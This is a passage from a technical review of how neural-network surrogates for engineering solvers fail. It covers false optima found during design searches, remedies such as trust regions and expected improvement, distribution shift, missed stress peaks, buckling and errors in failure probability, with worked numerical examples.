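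Studies in other engineering fields have found similar failures:

- **Aircraft wings.** Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, recorded 6,629 solver requests during searches, and 4,009 of them returned no score. When they tried the meshing program on 1,000 wings from the original data, 999 worked. The surrogate had learned only from successful runs and often predicted high scores where the solver failed. The failures show that the solver could not analyse these wings, not that nobody could build them.
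- **Oil wells.** *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs* (2026) found unusually large differences from the solver in three cases, mainly where the search ran near or beyond the edge of the training data.
- **Frequency filters.** *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compared searches with a surrogate and with the solver. The surrogate gave significantly worse designs for blocking a band of frequencies, but similar ones for letting a band through.
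- **Microchip components.** Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HFORD*, use the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target according to an accurate surrogate but misses it badly in the solver.

### Trust regions

One remedy is to limit how far the search can move before the next solver run. A trust-region search starts from a design that the solver has analysed and repeats these steps:

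1. Find the best predicted design within a set distance of the current one.
2. Run the solver on it.
3. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted improvement.
4. If the ratio is close to 1, move to the new design and widen the region. If the ratio is small or negative, shrink the region, and stay at the old design unless the new one is clearly better.

Suppose the network predicts that a change will cut the drift ratio from 0.0160 to 0.0148, and the solver gives 0.0157. The actual improvement is 0.0003, a quarter of the predicted 0.0012, so the next step should be shorter.

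Each step requires at least one solver run, and the search may stop at the best design in its neighbourhood while a much better one exists elsewhere. The usual proofs that the method converges require the surrogate's values and slopes to approach the solver's as the region shrinks. A network with fixed weights does not guarantee this, so engineers may have to correct or retrain it during the search. For steel frames, they also need a sensible measure of distance between designs, such as the number of members whose section has changed.

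A version that takes less computation adds a penalty for moving away from known designs and runs the solver only at the end. *Optimizing Sensor Placement for Hydrogen Leak Detection in Enclosed Infrastructure* (Wang, Tan Jerome and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to place gas sensors in a car park. Without the penalty, the surrogate overestimated a layout's score by 0.11, when the best layouts scored about 0.83. With the penalty and several other changes, the predicted and actual scores differed by 0.017, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The final layout scored slightly below the best one from the genetic algorithm that had supplied the training data. A search that stays close to known designs may not find much better ones.

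### Efficient global optimisation

In 1998 Jones, Schonlau and Welch published a method that decides where to run the solver next. It uses Gaussian process regression, which gives each untested design a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ. If the best value from the solver so far is f, and lower values are better, the expected improvement from running the solver on a new design is

EI = (f − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f − μ)/σ

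The program runs the solver on the design with the highest expected improvement, adds the result to the data and refits the surrogate. It repeats these steps until the expected improvement is negligible.

Suppose the best frame so far has a roof displacement of 10 mm. The predicted displacement is 9.8 mm for frame A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and 10.2 mm for frame B, with a standard deviation of 1 mm. The expected improvement is 0.20 mm for A and 0.31 mm for B, so the program analyses B first. B's predicted displacement is worse, but it is uncertain enough to leave a good chance of a large improvement.

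A favourable error can still attract the search, but it wastes a solver run instead of producing a false optimum, because the final design is the best of those the solver has analysed. The method has trouble with large frames. Affinita and colleagues note that this family of methods needs more runs as the number of design variables grows. Every code limit also needs its own surrogate, and the basic method runs one analysis at a time. If σ is too small in some region, the search may never test designs there.

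### Adding solver runs near the current optimum

Engineers can instead search with a neural network, run the solver on the best designs, add the results to the training data, retrain the network and search again. Retraining on the solver's result for a false optimum corrects the prediction error that produced it.

After finding the ceramic-stress errors, Yeh added the 13 re-analysed designs to the 48 original training designs. This cut the error at the balanced designs from 13–17% to 1–3%. At the designs chosen for the lowest stress, the error fell from 26% to about 10%, and adding eight more designs in a further round hardly changed it. On four designs outside the training data, the average stress error fell from 14.0% to 6.7% after the first addition.

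The 23 extra solver runs took about three hours each, adding up to more than a third of the solver time used for the original data. They did not produce a better design for ceramic stress, since the lowest confirmed value was 12.86 MPa and the original data already included 10.55 MPa. Their main use was to show that the predicted improvement was not real.

New solver runs improve the surrogate only around the designs they cover. *Adaptive Multi-Fidelity Structural Optimization under Fluid-Structure Interaction* (2026) modelled the surrogate's error during a structural search and found that the error was generally smaller near clusters of analysed designs. Some points far from the optimum still had large errors at the end. These errors may be harmless in that search but would matter to anyone who reused the surrogate for another.

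The search also has to use the new results when choosing which designs to propose next. In *WingBench*, solver feedback helped the conventional optimisers deliver valid wings when it changed their later proposals, although one of them delivered valid wings of lower aerodynamic quality.

### Penalising uncertainty

A search can also avoid doubtful predictions by adding a margin to each one. For drift, the constraint becomes

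μ + kσ ≤ limit

where σ is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and k sets the degree of caution. A margin of 2σ would be enough for about 98% of single predictions with normal errors, but it is not enough after a search. In the example with 1,000 frames, the best predicted drift of 0.0140 becomes 0.0149 with a margin of two standard deviations, so the frame still passes. The margin has to exceed 2.2 standard deviations to reject the average winner, and 3.2 to cover its full understatement.

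A margin of 3.2 standard deviations is about 10% of the drift in this example. Frames that meet the limit without the margin may need more steel to satisfy it, and the search may reject good designs because the training data contain few like them. Expected improvement instead treats uncertainty as a reason to run the solver. That makes sense while the engineer can still run it, but a penalty makes more sense when the engineer has to choose a design without further runs.

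Affinita and colleagues used a fixed limit instead of a margin, requiring the model's confidence to be at least 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the operating points near the glider's planned flight path. Applying this limit to every possible flying condition would have excluded good wings because of low confidence in conditions they never met. An engineer could likewise restrict the check on a building frame to the load cases the building code requires.

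Any such rule depends on an uncertainty estimate that still works on the designs a search produces. In *WingBench*, programs trained to predict solver failures scored 0.65 to 0.71 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the optimisers' proposals, they scored 0.41 to 0.75, so some were worse than guessing.

### Sending unfamiliar designs to the solver

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, July 2026) combines several of these remedies in reshaping road vehicles to reduce air drag. Its surrogate is a mixture of experts, in which several small networks each predict the drag and another network sets the weight of each prediction. The researchers ran an airflow solver on 450 shapes, 150 each for a people carrier, an SUV and a sedan, and trained the surrogate on 360 of them. Its average test error was 1.16%.

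The procedure has two checks. Before the search, a program compares the network's numerical representation of the starting vehicle with those of the training shapes. If the vehicle differs too much from them, the engineers run the solver on variants of it and train an additional expert. For a new sedan, this took 150 solver runs, 120 of them for training, and cut the average error from 14.9% to 1.8%.

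The second check applies to the best design that the search finds:

1. The program calculates how far the design lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction. The score is the share of training shapes that are no farther from the centre.
2. If the score is 0.6 or less, the program accepts the design without a solver run.
3. If the score is higher, the program runs the solver. It accepts the design if the prediction is within 2.5% of the solver's result and the solver confirms an improvement over the original vehicle.
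4. Otherwise, it runs the solver on more shapes near the design, retrains the network and restarts the search over the whole permitted range.

The people carrier and the original sedan passed without further training. For the SUV, the network predicted a drag coefficient of 0.3389, but the solver gave 0.3486. This 2.8% error exceeded the tolerance, so the program added runs and searched again. For the new design, the network predicted 0.3397 and the solver gave 0.3355. In this case, the extra runs improved both the prediction and the design, raising the confirmed drag reduction from 4.4% to 8.0%.

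The 2.8% error amounts to more than a third of the predicted gain. The SUV started at 0.3645, and the network predicted a reduction of 0.0256, but the solver gave a reduction of only 0.0159. A tolerance of 2.5% is therefore generous when the total improvement is between 4% and 10%. A tolerance set as a share of the predicted improvement would suit a design search better.

A search can also end on a design that performs better than predicted. For the people carrier, the refined SUV and the new sedan, the solver computed less drag than the network had. The SUV is the only case that tested step 4, so there is little evidence of how often that step succeeds or how many runs it usually needs.

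The score measures only how similar a design is to the training data, so the second check can miss the selection effect described at the start of this section. All 1,000 frames in that example could lie close to the centre of the training data. The program would then accept the selected frame, with its apparent drift of 0.0140, without running the solver.

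## What happens outside the training range

A network can be badly wrong outside its training range, even before a design search begins. A distribution shift is a difference between the training cases and the cases an engineer later gives the network. In published tests, the effect of such shifts has ranged from no loss of accuracy to a 35-fold increase in error.

### Three kinds of shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and results stays the same. Take a beam that rests freely on a support at each end and carries a load of w per metre. Its middle sags by

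5wL⁴ / 384EI

where L is the span, E the stiffness of the material and I a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending. Suppose a network has trained on spans of 6 to 9 metres and an engineer asks about 12 metres. The true sag is (12/9)⁴, or 3.2, times the sag at 9 metres. But a network built from straight pieces tends to continue in a straight line beyond its last training case. Extending the slope at 9 metres gives only 2.3 times the sag, which is 26% too low. A frame with more storeys than any in the training data is the same kind of shift.

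In a mechanism shift, the relation between inputs and outputs changes. If a builder clamps both ends of the beam, the sag falls to wL⁴/384EI, a fifth of its value with freely supported ends. A network with no input for the type of support receives the same inputs for both beams, so it predicts the same sag. If its training runs all had clamped ends, it will understate the sag of a freely supported beam by a factor of five, and more runs with clamped ends will not help. A new material law causes the same problem. Adding an input for the support or the material turns the problem into a covariate shift, which new solver runs can cover.

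Sampling bias comes from how engineers select the training cases. Suppose they use an archive of rectangular beams that all carry the same load per metre and have a depth d of one-twentieth of the span L, a common rule of thumb. For such beams I grows with the cube of the depth, so the sag is proportional to L⁴/d³. Since d = L/20 throughout the archive, the sag is proportional to L, and equally to d. A network could therefore fit the whole archive with the rule that deeper beams sag more, and a design search that used this rule to reduce sag would choose the shallowest beams available.

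Checking each parameter against its own range isn't enough, as the same archive shows. If the spans run from 6 to 12 metres and the depths from 300 to 600 mm, a 12-metre beam 300 mm deep is within both ranges, but it sags eight times as much as the archived 12-metre beam, which is 600 mm deep. A network that had learned to predict sag from span alone would give the same sag for both beams, and one that had learned to predict it from depth alone would give half as much for the shallow beam. Both networks would have a perfect test score on archived beams. NeuralSim's training data had a similar gap, since they included every steel section but almost no storeys made entirely of strong ones.

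### Handwritten digits as blocks of material

In an early study, *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) built finite-element test sets for all three kinds of shift. They turned images of handwritten digits into square blocks of material, with a background stiffness of 1 and a digit up to s times as stiff. They used a solver to stretch each block by half its width in both directions. The networks had to use the stiffness at 784 points to predict the change in strain energy, which is the energy stored in the deformed block.

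For the first two kinds of shift, the training data were 5,000 blocks, half with s = 100 and half with s = 90, including 1,000 held back for tuning. The test sets were as follows:

- For covariate shift, s was 75 or 50. A digit that stiff hardly deforms, so the energy is nearly the same as in the training blocks.
- For mechanism shift, s was 25 or 10. The digit now deforms along with its surroundings, which changes the energy.
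- For sampling bias, s stayed at 100, but the researchers selected new training blocks. In 9,800 of them a high total stiffness tended to go with a high energy, and in the other 200 with a low one. One test set was a fair sample of all blocks, and two had the second pattern in a stronger form.

"Mechanism shift" has a looser meaning here than in the beam example. The material law never changes, and the network receives every stiffness value as input, so the test only evaluates the same function outside the training range. Predicting the effect of a changed support would be harder for a network with no input describing that change.

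Ordinary training mixes all the runs and minimises the average error. Yuan and colleagues compared it with three methods that keep groups of runs apart and penalise a network for behaving differently on them. One of these, risk extrapolation, minimises

loss = R₁ + R₂ + λ × variance(R₁, R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the errors on the two training groups and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The other two methods compare the gradients of the groups' errors, or look for an internal representation from which one final layer works best for both groups. The researchers trained each network 15 times from different random starts and averaged the predictions. These are the resulting errors in energy:

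| Test set | Simple network, ordinary training | Simple network, with penalty | Convolutional network, ordinary training | Convolutional network, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, s = 75 | 55.5 | 39.9 | 22.5 | 8.8 |
| Covariate shift, s = 50 | 92.5 | 44.2 | 35.8 | 7.9 |
| Mechanism shift, s = 25 | 110.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 7.7 |
| Mechanism shift, s = 10 | 71.6 | 35.4 | 31.2 | 10.6 |
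| Sampling bias, fair sample | 29.2 | 18.2 | 13.2 | 11.7 |

The penalty columns give the most successful of the three methods for each network and kind of shift. (A convolutional network is a type designed for images.)

The simple network's error was 20.9 on held-back blocks from the training range and 92.5 at s = 50, although the energies had hardly changed. The energies in the s = 50 test set have a standard deviation of 44.9, so always predicting their average would have given about half the network's error.

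The convolutional network did much better, and with risk extrapolation its error stayed close to 10 or below under both of the first two shifts. It did less well on a second collection, made from letters instead of digits, where ordinary training gave an error of 28 on held-back blocks and 162 at s = 50. The best of the three penalties reduced the error at s = 50 only to 54, and no method had the lowest error on every test.

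Yuan and colleagues call sampling bias the most challenging of the three problems because the penalties helped least with it. It also caused the smallest errors, at least on the digits.

### Four industrial tasks

Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026), in *SIMSHIFT*, moved from toy blocks to four industrial tasks, and from one number per case to whole fields of stress, strain or temperature:

- **Hot rolling.** A hot metal slab passes between rollers, which make it thinner.
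- **Sheet forming.** A punch bends a steel sheet into a W shape.
- **Electric motor.** The rotor of a motor spins at its bursting speed.
- **Heatsink.** Air carries heat away from a set of metal fins. This is a fluid-flow problem, unlike the other three.

For each task, the researchers divided the range of one influential parameter in two, then trained on one part (the source) and tested on the other (the target). In hot rolling at medium difficulty, the source runs reduced the slab's thickness by 1% to 12.5% and the target runs by 12.5% to 15%, so the test went only slightly beyond the training range.

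The study included 1,508 networks trained at this difficulty, 52 with ordinary training and the rest with methods meant to reduce the loss of accuracy. The next table gives the average errors after ordinary training, first on the source and then on the target. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of the training data.

| Task | Shifted parameter | GraphSAGE (message passing) | PointNet (one summary of all points) | Transolver (transformer) |
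|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | Reduction in thickness | 0.025 → 0.262 | 0.035 → 0.305 | 0.027 → 0.940 |
| Sheet forming | Sheet thickness | 0.080 → 0.181 | 0.105 → 0.152 | 0.067 → 0.072 |
| Electric motor | Diameter of a rotor slot | 0.234 → 0.308 | 0.188 → 0.267 | 0.059 → 0.057 |
| Heatsink | Number of fins | Not tested | 0.428 → 0.490 | 0.225 → 0.560 |

In hot rolling the error rose by a factor of 9 to 35, while in the motor task the best network lost no accuracy. Two other networks, tested only on the heatsink, had about twice the error on the target.

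Source scores do not predict which network will fail on the target. In hot rolling, GraphSAGE and Transolver were almost equally accurate on the source, but Transolver's target error was 3.6 times as large as GraphSAGE's. Transolver had done best on the forming and motor tasks, so an engineer who knew those results would probably have chosen it for rolling too.

A large relative rise in error can still leave a usable prediction if the original error was tiny. In rolling, the most important quantity is the plastic strain (permanent deformation) along the slab's centre line. Outside the training range, GraphSAGE's average error in this strain rose from 6.6% to 11.6%, and Transolver's rose from 7.9% to 43%. An error of 11.6% might be acceptable for a first comparison of designs.

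### Why some shifts do little harm

Setinek and colleagues measured how much the solver's results differed between the source and target sides of each split. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and converted its error rate into a distance. By the usual formula, their distances imply error rates of about 6% for hot rolling and the heatsink, 27% for sheet forming and 42% for the motor. Guessing would give 50%, so the motor's target results looked much like its source results. The rotor has fifteen varying dimensions and only elastic materials, and changing the range of one slot diameter probably adds little to the variety already in the training data. In rolling, the reduction in thickness directly determines how much the metal deforms, so the target strains are mostly larger than those in training.

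This distance is only a rough guide. Rolling and the heatsink have almost the same distance, but PointNet's error rose nearly ninefold in one and by 14% in the other. The classifier also needs solver results from the target, so it can help explain a loss of accuracy but cannot predict one before anyone has run the solver there.

Target cases can even be easier to predict than source cases. In sheet forming, all three networks predicted the sheet's displacement more accurately on the target. Transolver's error was 1.21 mm on the source and 0.55 mm on the target.

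A network can also extrapolate well if the response follows a simple law that the network happens to continue correctly. In a linear frame, a network that extrapolates in a straight line can therefore be right well beyond its training loads. The network fails when the structure starts to behave differently. The steel in the forming task has a stiffness of 210,000 MPa and yields at 410 MPa, at a strain of about 0.2%. At twice that strain, a straight line from elastic training data gives a stress of 820 MPa, but the solver's material law gives about 414 MPa. Yuan and colleagues left such new physical regimes out of their tests.

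Predictions can also fail when the physical response barely changes. In the digit blocks, halving the digit's stiffness had little effect on the energy, but it halved many of the network's inputs, and the simple network's predictions were badly wrong.

Design search makes harmful shifts away from the training data more likely because it looks for better results than those in the data. Yuan and colleagues report that in earlier work by Kim and colleagues, a network trained on weaker and softer composites lost accuracy sharply on stronger and stiffer ones, and the search became stuck at poor designs. The version of NeuralSim trained only on mid-height buildings likewise got many more drift verdicts wrong on lower and taller ones.

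Real projects often change several parameters at once. In a further test of hot rolling, Setinek and colleagues shifted the slab's surface temperature together with the reduction in thickness. They found that an average over all fields can hide a large increase in error in the one field that a new condition affects. GraphSAGE's average target error rose only from 0.262 to 0.268, but its temperature error rose from 3.9 to 14.0 degrees.

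### Adaptation without new solver runs

An engineer who wants predictions for taller frames can describe thousands of them without running the solver on any. Domain adaptation uses such unsolved designs in training. In the version that Setinek and colleagues tested, one part of the network converts a design's parameters into a short list of numbers, φ, from which the rest of the network predicts the fields. Training minimises

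loss = error on solved source designs + λ × distance between φ(source) and φ(target)

Methods define the distance differently. Deep CORAL compares how the numbers in φ vary together in the two groups. DANN trains a classifier to tell the groups apart and adjusts φ to make that harder.

The idea comes largely from image recognition, where a photograph of a dog and a drawing of a dog should produce the same answer. It fits mechanics less well, because a slab that is 14% thinner should not produce the same answer as one that is 10% thinner. If training removed that difference from φ, the network could no longer predict the extra strain. The weight λ therefore has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough to keep such physical differences in φ.

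Choosing λ is hard without solver results for the target. One method estimates the target error from the source designs, by giving each one a weight of

β(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

where p is the density of designs in each group. This works if the groups overlap. In these tests they do not, so strictly every source design has a weight of zero, and any useful estimate depends on how the program smooths the densities. A poor choice can do great damage. In hot rolling, one combination of adaptation method and selection rule gave GraphSAGE a target error of 1.93, seven times its error without adaptation.

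With the best combination for each network and task, the average target error fell by 18% to 29%, but the errors in the separate fields fell less. For GraphSAGE in hot rolling, the average fell by 24%, while the errors in displacement, stress, strain and temperature fell by only 3% to 14%. In the test with two shifted parameters, the average fell by 17%, although the errors in stress, strain and temperature changed by about 2% or less and the displacement error rose by 11%. An average cannot fall by more than every error in it, so the averages with and without adaptation were most likely calculated with different formulas or from different sets of fields. Some gains are real, such as a 21% lower error in one measure of stress for Transolver in hot rolling, but the typical reduction is probably well below 25%.

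In sheet forming, adaptation cut Transolver's average target error by 24% and its separate stress and strain errors by 5% to 9%, but predictions of an important engineering quantity got worse. The error in the profile of sideways stress through the thickness of the sheet at its centre rose from 3% to 13% for Transolver and from 17% to 71% for GraphSAGE.

Part of this increase may come from how the researchers measured error. They divided each error by the true stress, which passes through zero inside a bent sheet because one face is stretched and the other is squeezed. An error of 3 MPa therefore counts as 1% where the stress is 300 MPa and as 300% where it is 1 MPa. On the source designs, Transolver's error by this measure is about 1,350%, which is hard to take literally. An engineer would need the error in megapascals along the profile to judge whether the adapted network was worse.

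Running the solver may also be quicker than adaptation. One hot-rolling run takes about 25 seconds on a laptop. Training GraphSAGE once takes about 3.5 hours on a powerful graphics processor, and trying all seven values of λ takes about 24 hours. In those 24 hours, the laptop could do about 3,500 runs one after another, and the whole target group contains only about 900. Adaptation makes more sense for the heatsink, where one run takes 11 to 18 hours on a single processor core. Even there, seven trainings of Transolver take as long as five to nine solver runs.

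### Fine-tuning on new solver runs

The alternative is to run the solver on some designs in the new range and continue training the existing network on the results, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning helps if much of what the network has already learned also applies to the new designs. For example, it made Mistral's crash model far more accurate on a pickup that was not in its original training data.

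To judge how many solver runs fine-tuning saves, engineers have to compare it with training a new network on the same number of runs. Two studies of airflow around vehicles made this comparison and reached different results. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) fine-tuned a network trained on SUVs for pickup trucks. With 100 pickup simulations, it was at least as accurate on all four predicted fields as a new network trained on 200. With 200, it beat a new network trained on 300. The earlier training therefore saved about 100 solver runs in each case. The gain was less consistent for total drag, which is usually the number a designer wants. In the version that predicted only surface fields, drag predictions improved at four of the five training sizes.

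Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, found that fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of their comparisons. Fine-tuning also made the networks less accurate on the vehicles they were first trained on. An engineer who takes a frame simulator trained on low buildings and fine-tunes it on tall ones should therefore test it again on low buildings before using it for both.

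The usual remedy for this forgetting is replay, which mixes some of the old runs with the new ones. *A transfer-learning-enhanced POD-FNN surrogate for rapid signal prediction and inverse fitting* (2026), a study of heat measurements, does this when it widens its parameter range. Nerrise and colleagues go further with Georeplay, which keeps old simulations that resemble the new vehicles and uses the updates from them only when they agree with the direction that reduces error on the new vehicles.

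Replay can make predictions worse after a mechanism shift. Suppose an engineer adds runs of freely supported beams to an equal number of old runs with clamped ends, but gives the network no input for the support. For the same span, load and section, the clamped beam sags 1 unit and the freely supported beam sags 5. Training on squared error pushes the prediction towards the average of 3, which is three times the correct value for the clamped beam and 40% too low for the freely supported one.

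Each method of fine-tuning needs solver runs in the new range. *Discrete energy as an exact label-free training objective for finite-element surrogates* points out that this applies to every new family of shapes, type of loading or finer mesh. Its own method of training on energy avoids those runs. For a linear structure, the energy of a predicted displacement u is

½uᵀKu − fᵀu

The program has to assemble the stiffness matrix K and the loads f for each new design but does not have to solve for the displacements. An engineer could therefore add taller frames to the training data with much less computation. The network still has to train on those frames, because the paper does not claim that the method predicts accurately for designs outside the training data.

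## Peak stress, instability and rare failure

Even within its training range, a network can be accurate on average but wrong at the point where a structure fails. Building codes apply their limits to every member and storey, so one overloaded column makes a frame fail the check. Training, however, minimises the average error. In a frame with 312 members, an average force error of 2% could mean 2% in every member, or 1.9% in 311 of them and 30% in one column.

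Stress fields have the same problem. Suppose the stress is 100 MPa in 999 of a plate's 1,000 elements and 300 MPa in the last one, beside a hole. A network that predicts 200 MPa beside the hole and is correct everywhere else has a field error of about 3% but understates the peak stress by a third.

### From displacement errors to stress errors

Many networks predict displacements, and a program then calculates the stresses from the differences in displacement between neighbouring nodes. A steel bar 1 metre long under a tension of 200 MPa stretches by 1 mm, and a 10 mm element of it stretches by 0.01 mm. If the network misplaces the two ends of that element by 0.002 mm each, in opposite directions, each error is only 0.2% of the bar's total stretch, but together they make the element's stretch wrong by 0.004 mm and its stress wrong by 40%. If the elements were half as long, the same errors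 would make the stress wrong by 80%.

Cao and Song (2026), in *The norm, not the labels*, measured this effect on solid blocks with up to three spherical cavities, clamped on one face. They trained networks on 1,024 blocks and tested them on 256 others, with four loads on each. The stress is von Mises stress, a single number that engineers compare with a metal's yield strength.

| Method | Displacement error | Stress error over all elements | Error in the peak stress |
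|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, trained on displacement error | 1.7% | 29.6% | 48.8% |
| Transformer, trained on displacement error | 4.7% | 37.0% | 78.4% |
| Transformer, trained on energy error | 2.3% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Transformer, trained on energy without solver results | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| Polynomial approximation, no network | 0.8% | 4.5% | 22.3% |

The graph network had the lowest displacement error of the four networks, yet its peak stress was wrong by about half. (The 78.4% for the first transformer owes much to a single block, on which one of three training runs went badly wrong.)

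The two transformers trained on solver results differ only in how the loss measures an error. The usual loss depends on eᵀe, the sum of the squares of the displacement errors e at all the nodes. The energy error depends on eᵀKe, where K is the stiffness matrix. It is small when a group of neighbouring nodes is moved too far by the same amount, because the elements between them hardly deform, and much larger when neighbours are moved in opposite directions, as in the steel bar. The usual loss is the same for both patterns if the errors are the same size. Switching to the energy error cut the median stress error by a factor of 6.1.

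The energy of a predicted displacement exceeds that of the solver's answer by exactly ½eᵀKe, where e is the error in the displacement and K is the stiffness matrix. Training a model to minimise energy therefore also minimises this difference, even without solver results, which explains why the third transformer did almost as well as the second.

The polynomial approximation and the second transformer had nearly the same stress error over all elements, but their errors in the peak differed almost sixfold. Smooth polynomials can follow the broad pattern of stress through a block, but probably cannot rise steeply enough beside a cavity. A low average error, even for stress, therefore does not guarantee an accurate peak. The error can also be lower at the peak than on average, as it was for the graph network on flat plates with holes (32% at the peak and 58% over all elements).

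These peak errors have no sign, so an engineer cannot tell from them whether a network usually errs on the safe side. The solver's own peak may also be unreliable. Where the clamped face meets a free one, the theoretical stress is generally infinite, so the computed stress keeps growing as the mesh gets finer.

### Plates with holes and missing peaks

In *Mesh Graph Neural Network Framework for Accelerating Finite Element Simulation*, Kunz and Choudhary (2026) trained a graph network to predict stress directly in flat steel plates under tension. They ran the solver on 11 plates under 20 loads each, then tested the network on new hole shapes. R² was 0.97 for a hexagon, 0.71 for a triangle and 0.32 for a figure of eight. For a large J-shaped hole it was below zero, meaning the network's predictions were worse than using the average stress everywhere.

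The paper gives no separate error for the peak stress. For the hexagon, its best case, the largest errors were at the edge of the hole, where the stress is highest. R² can be 0.97 despite large errors there, because most of the nodes lie elsewhere. The solver results may also be poor at the smallest hole in the training data, which was 25 mm across, the same as the target element size.

*Towards Structure-Aware Surrogate Modeling*, a 2026 study of contact stress in the knee, calls the same weakness "peak-shaving" and reports separate errors for the maximum and the 95th percentile. One likely cause in graph networks is over-smoothing, which *LiftGCN* (2026) links to the loss of sharp variations in stress. *PI-GINOT* (2026), which predicts how dog-bone-shaped test specimens stretch, attributes its remaining errors to narrow specimens and sharp changes of width, where its smooth network does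 not calculate local slopes accurately enough.

Some published scores leave out the peak. *Imposing Boundary Conditions on Neural Operators via Learned Function Extensions* (2026) excludes the highest 0.2% of values from its field errors and instead scores how well the network locates them. This is reasonable where the theoretical stress is infinite, but the field error then doesn't measure how accurately the network predicts the highest stresses.

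How much a missed stress peak matters depends on the material and the load. Under a steady load, ductile steel can yield beside a hole and pass the force to the metal around it. A brittle material may crack there, and a load that repeats millions of times can start a fatigue crack even in ductile steel.

### Buckling and other abrupt changes

Small errors also matter more when a structure is close to a sudden change in behaviour. A column with hinged ends buckles at a load of

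P_cr = π²EI / L²

where L is its length and EI its resistance to bending. Real columns are slightly bowed from the start, and a load P magnifies the bow by about 1/(1 − P/P_cr). The bow doubles at half the buckling load and grows 20-fold at 95% of it. Suppose a network overestimates the buckling load by 5%. At half the true buckling load, it predicts a magnification of 1.9 instead of 2, which is harmless. At 95%, it predicts 10.5 instead of 20.

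A shallow arch can change shape even more abruptly. It sinks a little as the load grows, then snaps through into an upside-down curve. Suppose the solver gives a sag of 10 mm at 95 kN and 110 mm at 105 kN because the arch snaps somewhere in between. A smooth function fitted to these runs predicts about 60 mm at 100 kN, a position in which the arch cannot rest. If the arch snaps at 98 kN, this prediction is about 50 mm too small. More runs near the jump narrow the range of loads with bad predictions but cannot eliminate it, because a smooth function cannot jump.

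Predicting the load at which the arch snaps or the column buckles can help, because that load usually varies smoothly with the dimensions. But its slope changes suddenly where one form of buckling replaces another, for example when a rectangular column becomes deeper than it is wide and starts to bow in the other direction.

Contact and cracking change a structure's stiffness suddenly. Suppose a prop stands 5 mm below a beam and takes 100 kN to compress by each millimetre. If the beam sags by 5.1 mm, it presses on the prop with 10 kN. A network that predicts a sag of 4.9 mm is wrong by only 4%, but its prediction implies no force on the prop. In a collapse, there may be no equilibrium for the solver to find, so engineers may discard the run before training.

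### When a structure can buckle in several ways

A perfectly straight column can buckle to the left or to the right. If half the training runs end 50 mm to the left and half 50 mm to the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is zero deflection, which describes a column that has not buckled. Engineers can avoid this by giving each solver model a small initial bow and supplying that bow to the network as an input. But they seldom know a column's exact imperfections before it is built.

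*Bi-FORK* (Zimmel, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) trained a generative network to produce several possible outcomes instead of one. The network starts from random noise, like a diffusion model, and generates the whole history of the deformation at once, so that a beam cannot start bowing to the left and finish bowing to the right. While it generates a batch of outcomes, an added repulsion pushes similar ones apart.

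The first test of Bi-FORK used slender beams that could buckle in any direction. An older generative network, GeoTDM, spread its samples evenly across the directions, but 99% of them were rejected for being too far from any valid shape. None of Bi-FORK's samples were rejected for this reason, and it generated 180 samples in 3.95 seconds.

The harder test used porous sheets that buckle into one, two or four patterns. In one four-pattern example, the network without the repulsion never produced one of the patterns in five repeats of 16 samples each. With the repulsion, that pattern made up 15% of the samples. Across the test set, the network found all four patterns in only about half of the four-pattern cases. The patterns in these sheets are shifted copies of one another, so they all have the same peak stress. In a building, where loads and neighbouring members are rarely symmetrical, a missing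 shape could be the dangerous one. The repulsion can also push samples away from valid shapes.

Thin shells such as tanks and silos are even harder to predict, because small dents can greatly reduce the load at which they buckle. *A Physics-informed Neural Network Approach for Robust Buckling Load Prediction* (2026) trains on measured buckling loads of conical shells instead of solver results. Few such measurements exist, so it also uses estimates from shell theory and a description of how well each shell was made.

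### How a small error changes a failure probability

Design codes usually allow for uncertain loads and strengths through safety margins, but engineers sometimes calculate the probability of failure directly. Suppose the demand on a column, as a fraction of its capacity, follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The column fails when the fraction exceeds 1, which is three standard deviations above the mean. The probability of failure is 0.00135, or about 1 in 740.

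A network that underestimates the fraction by 3% predicts failure only when the true fraction exceeds 1/0.97, or 1.031. That is 3.31 standard deviations above the mean, so the error cuts the estimated probability of failure by almost two-thirds, to 0.00047, or about 1 in 2,100. For a safer column with a mean of 0.60, the same error would cut the estimate by almost three-quarters.

A network can cause a similar error even when its average error is zero. Suppose each prediction is 10% closer to the mean than the true value is, so the network underestimates the peaks. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 0.09, and the estimated failure probability is 0.00043, even though R² is 0.99.

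The assumed loads matter just as much, and even a perfect network would not correct an error in them. If the true standard deviation of the demand is 0.11 instead of 0.10, the failure probability is 0.0032, more than twice the original figure.

### Li and Xiu's counter-examples

*Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models* (Li and Xiu, 2010) gives a rule of thumb that a random sample used to estimate a failure probability should contain at least ten failures. For the first column, that means about 7,400 solver runs. Running a surrogate on all the samples is much faster, but the paper proves that the resulting probability can be badly wrong no matter how accurate the surrogate is.

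A structure can be described by a function g that is negative when the structure fails. In the simplest example, g is zero everywhere, so the structure never fails. A surrogate that returns −1/N everywhere gets arbitrarily close to g as N grows, but for every N it predicts that the structure is certain to fail.

In the second example, a random input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. For negative inputs g is −1 and the structure fails, and for positive inputs g is 0 and it survives, so the failure probability is 1/2. A polynomial fitted to this step oscillates around the true values, so it falls below zero for about half of the positive inputs and raises the estimated failure probability to about 3/4. Adding terms to the polynomial reduces its average error towards zero, but the estimate stays near 3/4.

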